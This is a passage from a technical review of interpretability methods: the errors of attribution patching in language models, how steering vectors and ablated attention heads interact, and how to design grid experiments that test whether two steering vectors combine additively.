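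The method needs one extra backward pass per layer. Kramár and colleagues looked at the three MLP neurons whose ranks improved most. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 times and 12 times the total effect, as the cancellation account predicts. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

### Splitting the error into two parts

Zhang and Wang apply Taylor's theorem to a single patch:

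f(a + δ) − f(a) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

The second term is the quadratic error, and the remainder Φ is at most L‖δ‖³/6 in size, where L is an upper bound on how fast the Hessian H changes along the patch.

The quadratic error takes one Hessian-vector product and no real patch. Dividing its size by that of the first-order estimate gives what Zhang and Wang call the reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |g·δ|)

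A score of 0.1 means curvature should change the estimate by about 10%. At a score near 1, curvature could double the estimate or cancel it. The score is closely related to the radius formula for steering directions. If we ignore the third derivative, a push lies within the radius for tolerance τ exactly when R is at most τ.

One attention head in GPT-2 Small shows how the reliability score works. The head detects repeated tokens, and it matters for the task of naming the right person after "When John and Mary went to the store". Its real effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. The first-order estimate was 0.174, which ranked it 27th, where a search for the main components would probably miss it. Its reliability score was 1.32, a clear sign that the first-order estimate was unreliable. Adding the quadratic term raised the head's rank to 12th and its estimate to 0.404, which is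 still only about half the real effect.

The score is a useful but imprecise general warning. On 3,600 combinations of component and prompt in Pythia-410M, it had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the true relative error. Flagging every estimate with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the errors larger than half the effect. However, this threshold flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. The score worked much better when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of cases with the smallest patches. A bad estimate then scored higher than a good one more than 97% of the time.

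#### One step or several

The one-step correction adds the quadratic term to the estimate. This helps when the remainder is small, but it can make the estimate worse for a large patch. For example, it does so when an attention weight follows the sigmoid from the discussion of attention and its score rises from −1 to 5.

| Estimate | Change in the weight |
|---|---|
| Slope at the start | 1.180 |
| Slope and curvature at the start | 2.815 |
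| Five steps, each with its own slope and curvature | 0.750 |
| True change | 0.724 |

The sigmoid bends upwards at the start. The one-step correction extrapolates this bend, but the curve soon bends the other way and flattens out. An attention weight can't rise by more than 1, so the first two estimates are both impossible.

The multi-step correction divides the patch into K equal steps and recalculates the gradient and Hessian at the start of each:

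Σₖ [ gₖ·δ/K + ½ δᵀHₖδ/K² ]

With K steps, each step is K times shorter, so its remainder is up to K³ times smaller. Summed over all K steps, the bound on the total remainder is K² times smaller. Five steps should cut that bound to 1/25 of its one-step value, but they take five times as many backward passes as the one-step correction.

### Fourteen comparisons

Zhang and Wang tested these estimates on 14 combinations of model and task. In the name task, the second prompt swaps the names. In the year task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a later year. In the third task, the model completes factual statements. For the year and factual tasks, Zhang and Wang made the second prompt by replacing one token with a random one. They measured the output by the log-probability of the correct next token.

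The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects.

| Task and model | First-order | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 Small | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Names, Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Names, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Names, Gemma 2 2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| Names, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
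| Years, GPT-2 Small | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Years, Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 |
| Years, Gemma 2 2B | 7.4 | 0.6 | – |
| Years, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Facts, Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| Facts, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 |
| Facts, Gemma 2 2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Facts, Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Facts, Gemma 2 9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

First-order error ranged from 7% to 69%, depending more on the task than on model size, which showed no clear trend. On the names task, the quadratic term explains much of the error in every model except Pythia-410M. In that model, the one-step correction more than doubled the error, as it does in the sigmoid example, and five steps reduced it to slightly below its original level.

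The factual rows are harder to explain. Five steps barely helped in three of the five models, although the bound on the remainder should have fallen to 1/25 of its size. Zhang and Wang also tried averaging the slope at ten points along each patch, which must converge to the real effect with enough points. In the three models where they had enough compute to try this, it left about the same error as the five-step correction. On the name task in Pythia-410M, even 35 points left an error of 18.5%. Smooth curvature along the patch therefore can't account for all of the error in these rows. The response may change abruptly between the sampled points, or numerical noise or a mismatch between the estimate and the real patch may add to the error. Until the cause is known, the factual figures are weak evidence about curvature.

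#### The typical patch and the important one

The table covers only the most influential components, where errors matter most in a circuit search. Median errors over all components depend strongly on what the patch replaces. These errors are relative to each component's own effect, unlike those in the table.

| Patched activation | First-order | One-step correction |
|---|---|---|
| Output of one attention head | 4–7% | 0.5–1.3% |
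| One neuron, after its activation function | 4–6% | 4–6% |
| One neuron, before its activation function | 33–35% | 12–16% |
| Output of a whole MLP | 46% | 16% |
| Residual stream at one position | 42–45% | 14% |

Patching a typical attention head has an almost linear effect, but patching the whole residual stream does not, which agrees with Nanda's early observation. The last row is the relevant one for steering, because steering vectors are usually added to the residual stream. However, adding a weak vector changes the stream much less than replacing it does.

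The choice of measure made a smaller difference. For neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, the first-order error was 33% when Zhang and Wang used the correct token's logit, 39% with a logit difference and 41% with a log-probability.

### Which curvature causes the error

Zhang and Wang attribute the error to the whole downstream network, not to the patched neuron's activation function, whose curvature was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the output. When they tried to correct the estimates using only the activation function's curvature, the error exceeded 750%, far more than without the correction.

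These results don't show that the neuron's own curve is unimportant. Let A be the activation function, z the neuron's input and m the measure as a function of the neuron's output. By the chain rule, the curvature of the measure with respect to z is

m′ A″(z) + m″ A′(z)²

The first term is the neuron's own curvature, A″, multiplied by m′, the slope of everything downstream. The second is the downstream curvature. Zhang and Wang compared the total with A″ alone, and leaving out m′ could produce a poor correlation even if the first term were larger than the second. Their component medians suggest that the first term is often larger. In Pythia-410M, the error was 35% for patches before the activation function and 4% for patches after it, where the first term is absent.

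For steering, the question doesn't arise. The residual stream has no activation function of its own, so all of the curvature is downstream.

The amount of downstream computation may therefore matter. In GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Wang estimated how fast the Hessian changes along each patch. The median estimate fell steadily from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, so the quadratic correction should be more reliable in late layers. Gemma 2 2B showed no such trend.

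### Correcting estimates with a few real patches

Running a few real patches and learning from the errors can also improve the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) do this with Guided-AP, described in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. Their method relies on two regularities. The errors of many components tend to have the same sign on a given prompt, and a component's error on one prompt tends to be similar to its error on other prompts for the same task.

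For a single prompt, Guided-AP runs real patches on a small sample of components, chosen to include both large and small estimates. It adds the median error in this sample to every unchecked estimate. It uses the remaining computing time to run real patches on the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma 2 9B, Guided-AP checked 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer. Its average error was 17% to 26% lower than when all the computing time was used to check the largest estimates. In Qwen3 14B and 32B, the reduction was 11% to 24%.

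The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the components with the largest estimates and applied it to the rest, the average error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on the name task in Gemma 2 9B. Components with large effects evidently have different errors from the others, so a researcher who checks only the strongest interventions learns little about the weak ones.

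Another correction relies on errors that repeat across prompts. Zhang and colleagues used real patches on some prompts to measure each attention head's average error, then used it to adjust the head's estimated average effect on new prompts. For factual completion in two Qwen models, this cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% without any real patches on the new prompts. On the name task in Qwen2.5 7B, it raised the error by 52%. They had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimate was large, and the errors there poorly predicted its average error.

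Because the errors share a sign, they accumulate when many estimates are added up. If 1,000 estimates are each too high by 0.001, each error is easy to miss, but the sum is too high by 1. Errors with random signs would mostly cancel.

### Models where the estimate fails

Attribution patching can be accurate in one model and inaccurate in another with a similar purpose. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instruction, for example by changing "left" to "right", and patched the attention block's output in selected layers of the part that generates movements. The estimated effects had a correlation of 0.95 with the real effects in GR00T N1.7, but 0.09 in π0.5, which is not significantly different from zero.

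Some estimates in π0.5 had the wrong sign. For changes of direction, the slope predicted effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013 in four layers, while the real effects were −0.05 or lower. Without the direction instructions, the correlation was still only 0.10, although the rank correlation rose to 0.25.

Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear responses accumulate over the layers after the patch. Their measure may also have contributed. They used a squared-error loss against a recorded demonstration. Unlike log-odds, this loss has little slope near its minimum. π0.5 reacted only weakly to most of the altered instructions, so many of its runs may have started close to that minimum.

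The forum post *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* also used a loss. In three families of language models, attribution patching captured only 23% to 47% of the real effect at a coefficient of 1, in every combination of model and layer with a clear enough signal to measure. In the docstring model, however, the slope overestimated the effect for the outlying connections, so no single factor will correct first-order estimates everywhere. The direction of the error depends on whether the response bends upwards or downwards between the two activations.

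### Taking the gradient halfway

Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the quadratic error of a full patch disappears if we take the gradient at the midpoint, a + ½δ, instead of at the start. The two ends of the patch lie at +½δ and −½δ from the midpoint, so the quadratic term contributes ⅛ δᵀHδ at both and cancels when we subtract one from the other. Only a third-order error remains, and we don't need the Hessian.

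When an attention score rises from 0 to 2, the attention weight rises by 0.381. A linear estimate gives 0.500 using the slope at the start and 0.393 using the slope at the midpoint.

Averaging the slopes at the two ends also removes the quadratic error. In this example the average gives 0.355, which misses the true value of 0.3808 by about twice as much as the midpoint estimate does, and in the opposite direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that this relation between the errors holds approximately whenever the higher-order terms are small. Adding one third of the end-point average to two thirds of the midpoint estimate is therefore more accurate than using either alone, and here it gives 0.3805.

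Some test sets include every pair of prompts in both directions, so averaging over the set automatically combines estimates from both ends of each patch. For patches at the last state before the output, the quadratic errors of ordinary attribution patching then cancel in the average. This average can look accurate even when the estimates for individual prompts are poor. Earlier in the network, the cancellation is incomplete because the unpatched activations differ between the two directions.

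The midpoint differs for every component, so this method needs a separate backward pass for each. That would defeat the purpose of attribution patching in a search over 120,000 patches, but it takes little compute for a handful of steering vectors. We add half the intended push, compute the gradient there, and take its dot product with the full push αu.

### What accurate single estimates leave out

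Suppose the effect of two vectors is

F = α + β − ½αβ

Each vector alone has an effect exactly equal to its coefficient, so the first-order estimates have no error and both reliability scores are zero. With both coefficients at 1, the estimates sum to 2, but the joint effect is 1.5. Comparing attribution patching with single patches cannot detect this discrepancy, because the mixed term is zero in every run involved.

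First-order estimates at one site always add, whatever the vectors are, so summing them doesn't test whether the real effects add. Nanda counts this as an advantage, since an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. He also notes that the rule fails for heads in different layers, and that attribution patching works badly for patching several activations at once because it ignores how they interact.

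Taking the gradient at the midpoint of the joint intervention still hides the interaction. In the example, both slopes at that midpoint (α = β = ½) are 0.75. They sum to the exact joint effect of 1.5, but neither vector alone has an effect of 0.75, because the midpoint gradient splits the interaction of −0.5 equally between them. Tanyel and Ayvaz's formula shows the same for partial patches. When a patch copies only part v of the full displacement and leaves out the rest r, the gradient at the midpoint of the full displacement misses −½ vᵀHr, half of the leading interaction between v and r. To measure the interaction, we need to take the gradient at a separate midpoint for each intervention. In the example, this gives effects of 1 for u, 1 for v and 1.5 for both, so the interaction is 1.5 − (1 + 1) = −0.5.

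The Hessian corrections for single patches also omit interactions between patches. They use the curvature along each displacement, δᵢᵀHδᵢ, while a joint patch adds the mixed term δᵢᵀHδⱼ. One variant of Zhang, Zheng and Wang's method treats the mixed terms as noise. It changes all components at once in random directions and estimates each one's own curvature from the result. The mixed terms enter with random signs, so averaging over many draws removes them. The researchers caution that small errors on isolated effects don't guarantee accurate predictions for an intervention on a whole circuit.

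A method suited to estimating joint effects can be a poor choice for estimating single effects. GIM, a method from Edin and colleagues, flattens the softmax to capture joint effects. Zhang and Wang found that it estimated single effects significantly worse than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

#### Patches are not steering vectors

Patch errors are also hard to apply to steering because the displacements differ. In Zhang and Wang's smoothness tests of attention heads, the median patch had a length of 0.73 in GPT-2 Small and 4.81 in Gemma 2 2B. These lengths describe changes to one head's output before the model maps it into the residual stream. A steering vector changes the stream itself, often at many positions, and Shih and colleagues found that it can be many times longer than the natural differences between prompts.

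The direction of the displacement matters as well as its length. A full patch produces an activation that the model has on a real prompt, while steering may produce one that no prompt would. Patching also uses a different displacement for each pair of prompts, while steering adds the same vector on every prompt. The slope and curvature along that vector can change from prompt to prompt, so we can't infer the error for a particular steering vector from a low median error over patches, even at the same site and with the same length.

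## Experiments that combine interventions, and how to test a new pair

Even exact measurements of each vector's separate effect don't show how the vectors interact. Direct evidence requires applying several interventions in the same run. Researchers have done this with steering vectors, with patched attention heads and with cues in the prompt, and the results differ considerably.

### Steering vectors at matched strengths

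Erramilli steered Qwen2.5 7B with eight vectors, each the difference in activations between harmful and benign prompts at a different layer. He added 401 combinations of these vectors at the last prompt token. To measure the effect, he compared the log-probabilities of four refusal openings with those of four compliant ones, so he didn't need to sample text or use a judge.

He fitted two formulas to results at strengths of 0.5 and 1. The additive formula had 20 parameters, including corrections for strength. The second added a product term for each of the 28 pairs of vectors. He then tested both at a strength of 0.75 on 128 new combinations and 224 new prompts.

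| Formula | Parameters | Mean absolute error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 20 | 0.00379 | 0.983 |
| With pair terms | 48 | 0.00380 | 0.984 |

Adding the pair terms did not detectably reduce the error. The 95% interval for their effect ran from a 3.6% increase in error to a 5.7% reduction. Erramilli had decided beforehand that a 5% reduction would matter, so the experiment doesn't quite rule out a useful improvement. He presents the result as a reason to stop at the simpler formula, not as proof that the two are equivalent.

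The conditions also favored additivity. The test strength lay between the two strengths used in the fit, and all eight vectors came from the same contrast. The steering may also have been weak. An R² of 0.983 with a root mean square error of 0.0047 implies that the responses had a standard deviation of only about 0.036. If that figure is in units of log-probability, most effects were a few hundredths, and we would expect near-additivity at that size from Taylor's theorem. He also fitted the additive formula to combinations of vectors, so a good fit shows that some additive formula describes those combinations, but not that effects measured one vector at a time add up to the joint effect.

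*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) reports the opposite outcome. It covers 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, with separate combinations for fitting and testing, and measures the response on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Adding pair terms cut the held-out residual from 0.642 to 0.389 and raised the score for ranking the combinations correctly from 0.587 to 0.779. Results varied between subject areas.

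The two experiments differ in model, vectors, strength and measure, so it is unclear which difference matters most. A score that counts right and wrong answers can create interactions by itself, because an answer flips only when the combined effect crosses that question's threshold. The pair terms left about 60% of the residual unexplained, which could come from noise or from interactions among three or more vectors.

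### Joint success is a different question

Most studies of several steering vectors ask whether all the intended traits appear in the text. Let F be the score for the trait that u should produce. Rearranging the definition of the interaction gives

F(α,β) − F(α,0) = [F(0,β) − F(0,0)] + I(α,β)

These studies usually report the left side, which is the change in u's trait when v is added to u. This change equals v's side effect on that trait plus the interaction, and separating the two requires a run with v alone.

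*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* reports such changes for pairs of writing traits, like rhyme, emojis or a formal tone. The study first tuned a layer and coefficient for each vector alone, then combined two vectors in several ways. The table shows the average change in trait score (out of 100) relative to the single-vector runs.

| Method | Strength compared with the single runs | Change, Qwen2.5 7B | Change, Llama 3.1 8B |
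|---|---|---|---|
| Each vector at its own layer | Same | −26.6 | −18.9 |
| Second vector made perpendicular to the first | Same coefficients, second vector altered | −28.5 | −15.7 |
| Average of the two tuned vectors | Halved | −29.9 | −19.9 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 16 | New shared coefficient | −40.1 | −25.7 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 20 | New shared coefficient | −20.1 | −22.7 |

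Only the top row compares the same vectors at the same coefficients, and even there, if both vectors worked best at the same layer, one was moved down a layer. The perpendicular and averaging methods also reverted to separate layers whenever the two tuned layers differed. We can't calculate the interaction without knowing each vector's side effect on the other's trait.

Because the scale stops at zero, if an unsteered model scores 5 out of 100 for rhyme, no side effect can lower that score by more than 5 points. Many of these traits are probably rare in unsteered text. If so, most of a 19- or 27-point drop must be a negative interaction. Damage to the text is a likely cause. The tuning aimed for an average coherence of at least 75 with one vector, but pairs scored 41 in Qwen and 48 in Llama when each vector was applied at its own layer.

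*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* uses each vector at the same strength alone and in combination. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it adds the language vector at layer 6 with strength 4 and the vector that suppresses refusal at layer 14 with strength 6. But the study combines the scores for all the goals into a harmonic mean and compares it with the result of prompting for the same behavior. On average, the language and refusal vectors together scored higher than prompting in all four models, while the language and conciseness vectors generally scored lower.

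Neither result tests additivity. The harmonic mean can rise while one vector's effect shrinks. For example, it is 0.45 for scores of 0.9 and 0.3, but 0.6 for scores of 0.6 and 0.6. The paper conjectures that nearly perpendicular vectors combine better, but two pairings are too few to establish this, and the leading interaction depends on the Hessian, not on the angle alone.

*ORBIT* uses different strengths for different combinations. For plain addition, it searches for the largest coefficient that keeps the text coherent, separately for each set of traits. On a benchmark of conversational tones with Llama 3.2 3B, plain addition raised the average judge score by 1.95 points out of 10 when adding one tone, 0.66 when adding two and 0.27 when adding three.

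Exactly additive effects could also produce a decline like this. If coherence limits the total displacement, two perpendicular vectors of equal length must each shrink to 71% of the length a single vector could have, and three must each shrink to 58%. The gains fell further, to 34% and 14%, but some tones oppose each other. The vectors for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine similarity of −0.45, so each may weaken the other's tone as an ordinary side effect. The paper's own method rotates the activation instead of adding vectors, so its success is not evidence about addition.

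#### Few experiments vary both coefficients

Experiments that vary two steering coefficients, α and β, independently over a full grid are rare. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) sweeps a coefficient for a single feature, for a set of nearly perpendicular features and for a matched random direction. Steering the set jointly can reveal features that compensate for one another, but the main protocol varies only one coefficient, so it can't show how the interaction depends on α and β separately.

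Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez measured the interaction over a range of strengths, but only for one pair of directions at one site. Bigelow and colleagues tested a full grid, but it varies one steering coefficient and the number of examples in the prompt, rather than two steering coefficients. There is little published evidence about which combinations of α and β make additivity fail for two steering vectors.

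### Removing attention heads

Work on attention heads has gone further, mostly on the name task in GPT-2 Small, where the right answer is the name mentioned only once. Three heads called name movers copy that name to the output. Eight backup name movers can do similar work, and two negative name movers make names that earlier heads have started to copy less likely.

Erramilli removed these groups of heads by replacing each head's output with its average, and measured the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one. Joint removals used the same replacements as single removals, so the intervention strengths match.

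| Groups removed | First alone | Second alone | Sum | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers, backups | −0.46 | −0.35 | −0.81 | −1.87 | −1.06 |
| Name movers, negative name movers | −0.30 | +2.27 | +1.97 | +0.14 | −1.83 |

The backups seem unimportant while the name movers are working, but removing both groups does more than twice the damage expected from their separate effects. Removing the negative heads greatly increases the model's preference for the correct name when the name movers are present, but hardly does so when they are absent, because there is little left to suppress. The top row comes from one prompt format, and the bottom row is an average over eight. Replacing outputs with zero instead of the average gave the same ordering of interactions.

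Erramilli also tried to predict the effect of removing other subsets of these heads. An additive formula had a held-out R² of 0.752. Adding an interaction term between name movers and negative name movers raised it to 0.887, while adding one between name movers and backups raised it only to 0.774. The backup interaction is large when both groups are completely removed, but few of the tested subsets came close to that. An interaction can therefore be large at the strongest setting and still matter little for the mixtures someone intends to use. The reverse is also possible, so the test has to cover the intended range.

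#### When removing more does less harm

Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced heads' activations with those from a prompt with three unrelated names. Patching the 26 heads of the known circuit for this task lowered the log-odds by 4.75, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Patching the other 118 heads lowered them by 1.44. The sum is 6.19, but patching all 144 heads lowered the log-odds by only 3.68, less than patching the circuit alone. The same was true in 860 of the 1,000 prompts.

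The interaction is about +2.5, large enough to reverse the second effect. The outside heads help the model choose the right name when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong one when the circuit is gone, so patching them in the second case raises the log-odds by 1.08. Because of this reversal, no rescaling of the log-odds could make the two effects add.

A single head's interaction with the rest of the model grows roughly in proportion to the distance between the head's normal and patched activations. Among the six heads tested, the sign of this interaction depended on the head's role. It was negative for a name mover and positive for one of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name.

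The choice of prompts also changes the distance. For each head, the experiment compared a patch into the normal run with the reverse patch into the altered run. Without interactions, the two effects would be equal. The two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural. In the naming task, the correlation was 0.919 when the names were swapped and 0.509 when they were replaced with unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium, unrelated names gave a correlation of 0.15.

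The measurements also indicate that heads with similar functions aren't necessarily redundant. Removing the name movers raised one backup head's effect from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from hurting the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. But three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had almost no interaction with the name movers as a group, at most 0.02.

#### Pairs that both reinforce and replace each other

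Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, ran all 1,024 subsets of ten heads from the same circuit. This gives 256 measurements of the interaction for each pair, one for each setting of the other eight heads. They report the largest positive value, which they call synergy, and the size of the largest negative value, which they call redundancy.

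| Pair of heads | Average synergy | Average redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |

Duplicate-token and induction heads both help to detect that a name occurs twice, so they can replace each other. S-inhibition heads depend on these detector heads for the information they use to turn attention away from the repeated name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same dependence with a different kind of patch. In all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a detector head, each head had less effect once the other was removed.

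Pairs of name movers score on both measures, so the sign of their interaction can change with the state of the other heads. The same could happen with steering vectors, so testing u and v alone might not show how they interact when a third vector is added. The table's values are extremes over 256 settings, so typical interactions are smaller.

All of these experiments replace whole activations. They show that interactions in trained models can be as large as the effects themselves, but they don't measure the interaction for a small addition to the residual stream.

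### Cues and instructions in the prompt

Prompt cues have no coefficient to reduce, but experimenters can match the number of cues across conditions. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) asked five models to recommend movies after conversations that contained cues about a user's race, gender or age. The joint conversations had two cues about one attribute and two about another. The single-attribute conversations replaced one pair of cues with neutral remarks, so the remaining attribute still had two cues.

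One experiment measured the shift in movie recommendations relative to those made after a neutral conversation. The shift was defined as one minus the cosine similarity between embeddings of the movies' plot summaries. With both attributes present, it was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the shifts for each attribute alone.

That shortfall is weak evidence of an interaction, because distances may not add even when the underlying shifts do. As *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) explains for audits of model bias, two exactly additive shifts u and v produce a joint gap of ‖u + v‖. If they are perpendicular and equally long, this is 29% less than the sum of their lengths. For small shifts, one minus the cosine behaves more like a squared distance, so perpendicular shifts would add on that scale. But equally long shifts at an angle of 106° to 112° would still fall short by 28% to 38% without any interaction.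 Any rewording may also change a few recommendations at random, and the sum includes this effect twice, but the joint run only once.

Yan and colleagues also measured the share of recommended movies that fit a racial stereotype. This measure is signed, so it avoids the geometric problem. In Llama 3 8B, hints that the user was Black instead of White raised this share by 26 percentage points when other hints suggested a woman, but by only 10 points when they suggested a man, so the two attributes interact on this scale. Such interactions were uncommon, with 12 contrasts across all models and pairs of attributes remaining significant after correction for multiple tests.

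Inside the models, the hints combined more simply. In Llama 3 8B, the change in activations with race and gender hints together was on average 0.84 times the race change plus 0.80 times the gender change. Across all models and pairs, the best weighted sum of the two separate changes left an error about 35% as long as the joint change. The changes therefore combine only roughly linearly, and Yan and colleagues can't tell whether the shortfall in the output comes from this error or from the later layers.

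The loss is clearer with explicit instructions. *PRISM* told a judge model to give two properties more or less weight. With mild wording, each property's effect under joint instructions was on average about 0.81 times its effect alone, and with standard wording it was 0.63 times. Single effects therefore predicted joint effects less well when the wording was stronger, as often happens with stronger coefficients. The cause may differ, because instructions could change how the model interprets the task as well as how its score responds.

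### A test for two steering vectors

Few grids are available, so anyone who wants to combine two particular vectors will probably need to measure their interaction themselves. This is usually a small experiment when effects are measured in log-odds.

#### Choosing the measure and the range

The first step is to choose an output measure, and the log-odds between two fixed tokens after a fixed text are a good default. If the decision depends on something else, such as the share of responses that are refusals, the experimenter should run the same grid on that measure too, because a change of scale can create or remove an interaction.

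Next, each vector needs a sweep on its own. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that trait scores peaked at low to moderate values and then fell, while coherence dropped throughout, so a grid that extends past the peak mostly measures damage. The combined vector is usually longer than either vector alone, so coherence needs a separate check where both are at full strength.

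Replacing v with a random vector of the same norm is a useful control. If the random vector interacts with u in a similar way, the interaction probably comes from a general disturbance, such as an increase in the residual stream's norm, and has little to do with what v represents.

#### Running the grid

Four values of each coefficient are enough to start with, for example 0, ¼, ½ and 1 times the intended strength. This 4 × 4 grid takes 16 runs per prompt and gives nine measurements of the interaction. The runs where either coefficient is zero are essential because they provide the separate effects. Negative values belong in the grid if anyone will use them, since saturation can make the response depend on the sign.

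*What Can a Gaussian Process Design Test* (2026) explains, in a general setting, why scattering the same 16 runs over the plane would be a mistake. Additivity makes a definite prediction only for points that share coordinates, such as the four corners of a rectangle. A 4 × 4 grid contains nine independent relations of this kind, while a Latin hypercube, a popular design that spreads points evenly, contains none. In the paper's simulation, the grid detected a small product term with probability 0.81.

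An 8 × 2 grid, with eight values of one input at the two extremes of the other, detected the same term with a probability of 0.999. For steering, that would mean testing many values of α at two values of β. This design is good at detecting an αβ term, but it can't show how the interaction curves as β changes. The square grid is safer when the form of the interaction is unknown.

#### Pairing the prompts

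Every setting should use the same prompts, and the interaction should be calculated for each prompt before averaging, because the differences between prompts then largely cancel. Suppose the log-odds have a standard deviation of 2 across prompts. If each of the four runs uses a different set of 100 prompts, the standard error of the interaction is about 0.4. If all four runs use the same 100 prompts and the interaction has a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, the standard error falls to 0.03.

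Aghilar and colleagues apply the same idea when they estimate interactions from random samples, using one set of samples for all four runs. They prove that this lowers the variance of the estimate if runs that differ in one intervention are sufficiently correlated compared with runs that differ in both. Steering at moderate strength should normally meet this condition, because most of what makes a prompt's log-odds high or low is present in every run.

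Resampling the prompts many times gives a confidence interval. If several prompts come from one template, the resampling should keep them together, or the interval will be too narrow. Erramilli allows for this in the name task by resampling both the sentence frames and the pairs of names.

Testing many pairs of vectors also produces false positives. Ten pairs with nine grid points each give 90 interactions, and four or five of them would pass a 5% test by chance. Ong and colleagues faced this problem on a larger scale when testing for side effects. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results, and repeated the analysis on two separate sets of prompts.

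The average interaction should appear alongside its root mean square across prompts, because interactions of opposite sign cancel in the average.

#### Comparing the interaction with αβ

If the leading term explains the interaction, I/(αβ) is the same everywhere on the grid. The invented values below show a typical case where it isn't.

| I/(αβ) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | −0.120 | −0.105 | −0.075 |
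| α = 1 | −0.105 | −0.090 | −0.060 |
| α = 2 | −0.075 | −0.060 | −0.030 |

The ratio shrinks steadily toward zero as α + β grows, which suggests α²β and αβ² terms. Extrapolating to α + β = 0 gives −0.15, and a Hessian-vector product at the unsteered activation should give the same value. A prediction of −0.15αβ is 25% too large in magnitude when both coefficients are 0.5 and five times too large when both are 2.

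A smooth trend like this one is easy to model. Erratic ratios at the smallest strengths usually mean noise. A sudden change at a larger strength suggests that the model has left a plateau, in which case the grid needs more points around the jump, and a formula fitted at small strengths won't describe the effects beyond it.

#### Why the pushes can be too small

Erramilli derives a bound that explains why neither very small nor very large pushes work well. To estimate a slope, we divide the change in the output by the size of the push, ε. The error is at most

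½Kε + τ/ε + ν

Here K bounds the curvature along the push, τ is the error in the measured change before the division, and ν is the sampling error that remains afterwards. A large push adds curvature error, while a small one magnifies τ. If ν doesn't depend on ε, the bound is lowest at

ε = √(2τ/K)

Suppose K is 0.4 and each run has an error of up to 0.001, perhaps from low-precision arithmetic, so τ is 0.002. The best push size is then ε = 0.1, where the curvature and noise terms total 0.04. Noise alone contributes 0.2 at ε = 0.01, and curvature alone contributes the same amount at ε = 1.

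Measuring an interaction requires larger pushes than measuring a slope, because estimating uᵀHv means dividing by αβ. With α = β = ε, the four runs give an error of roughly cε + 4τ₁/ε², where τ₁ is the error in one run and c reflects the third derivatives. This error is smallest at ε = 2(τ₁/c)^(1/3). With τ₁ = 0.001 and c = 0.1, the best ε is about 0.43, and the total error is 0.065. At ε = 0.1, the best push for the slope, the error could reach 0.41.

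These constants are rarely known in advance, which is another reason to use a grid. A strength is useful if doubling or halving it barely changes the estimate. If no range of strengths meets this condition, the local slope or interaction can't be measured with that set-up, and it is better to predict from the responses at the intended strength.

#### One gain, several gains or pair terms

First-order estimates often overstate every effect at the intended strength by about the same factor. A single fitted number, called a gain, then corrects them all. Erramilli tested this in the small transformer he had trained on two random processes, with 32 possible interventions. He predicted the effects of combinations from gradients alone, then fitted one gain and tested it on new combinations.

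| Strength | R², gradients alone | R², with one gain | R², effects fitted from real runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.963 | 0.965 |
| 8 | 0.818 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

At the higher strength, saturation made the real effects smaller than the gradients predicted, and the gain removed most of that error. Eight real runs were enough to bring the R² to about 0.95 at both strengths.

Suppose the slopes predict effects of 1.0 and 0.8 for two vectors. If the measured effects are 0.75 and 0.60 and the joint effect is 1.35, a single gain of 0.75 corrects all three predictions. If the measured effects are 0.75 and 0.80 and the joint effect is 1.55, each vector needs its own gain. If the separate predictions are right but the joint effect is 1.3, no set of gains can match all three effects, and the formula needs a term in αβ. Erramilli defines the calibration dimension as the smallest number of corrections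 that brings the held-out error within a stated tolerance. In an artificial system with a strong interaction that has no first-order signal, every formula without pair terms had a held-out R² below 0.5, even with plenty of data.

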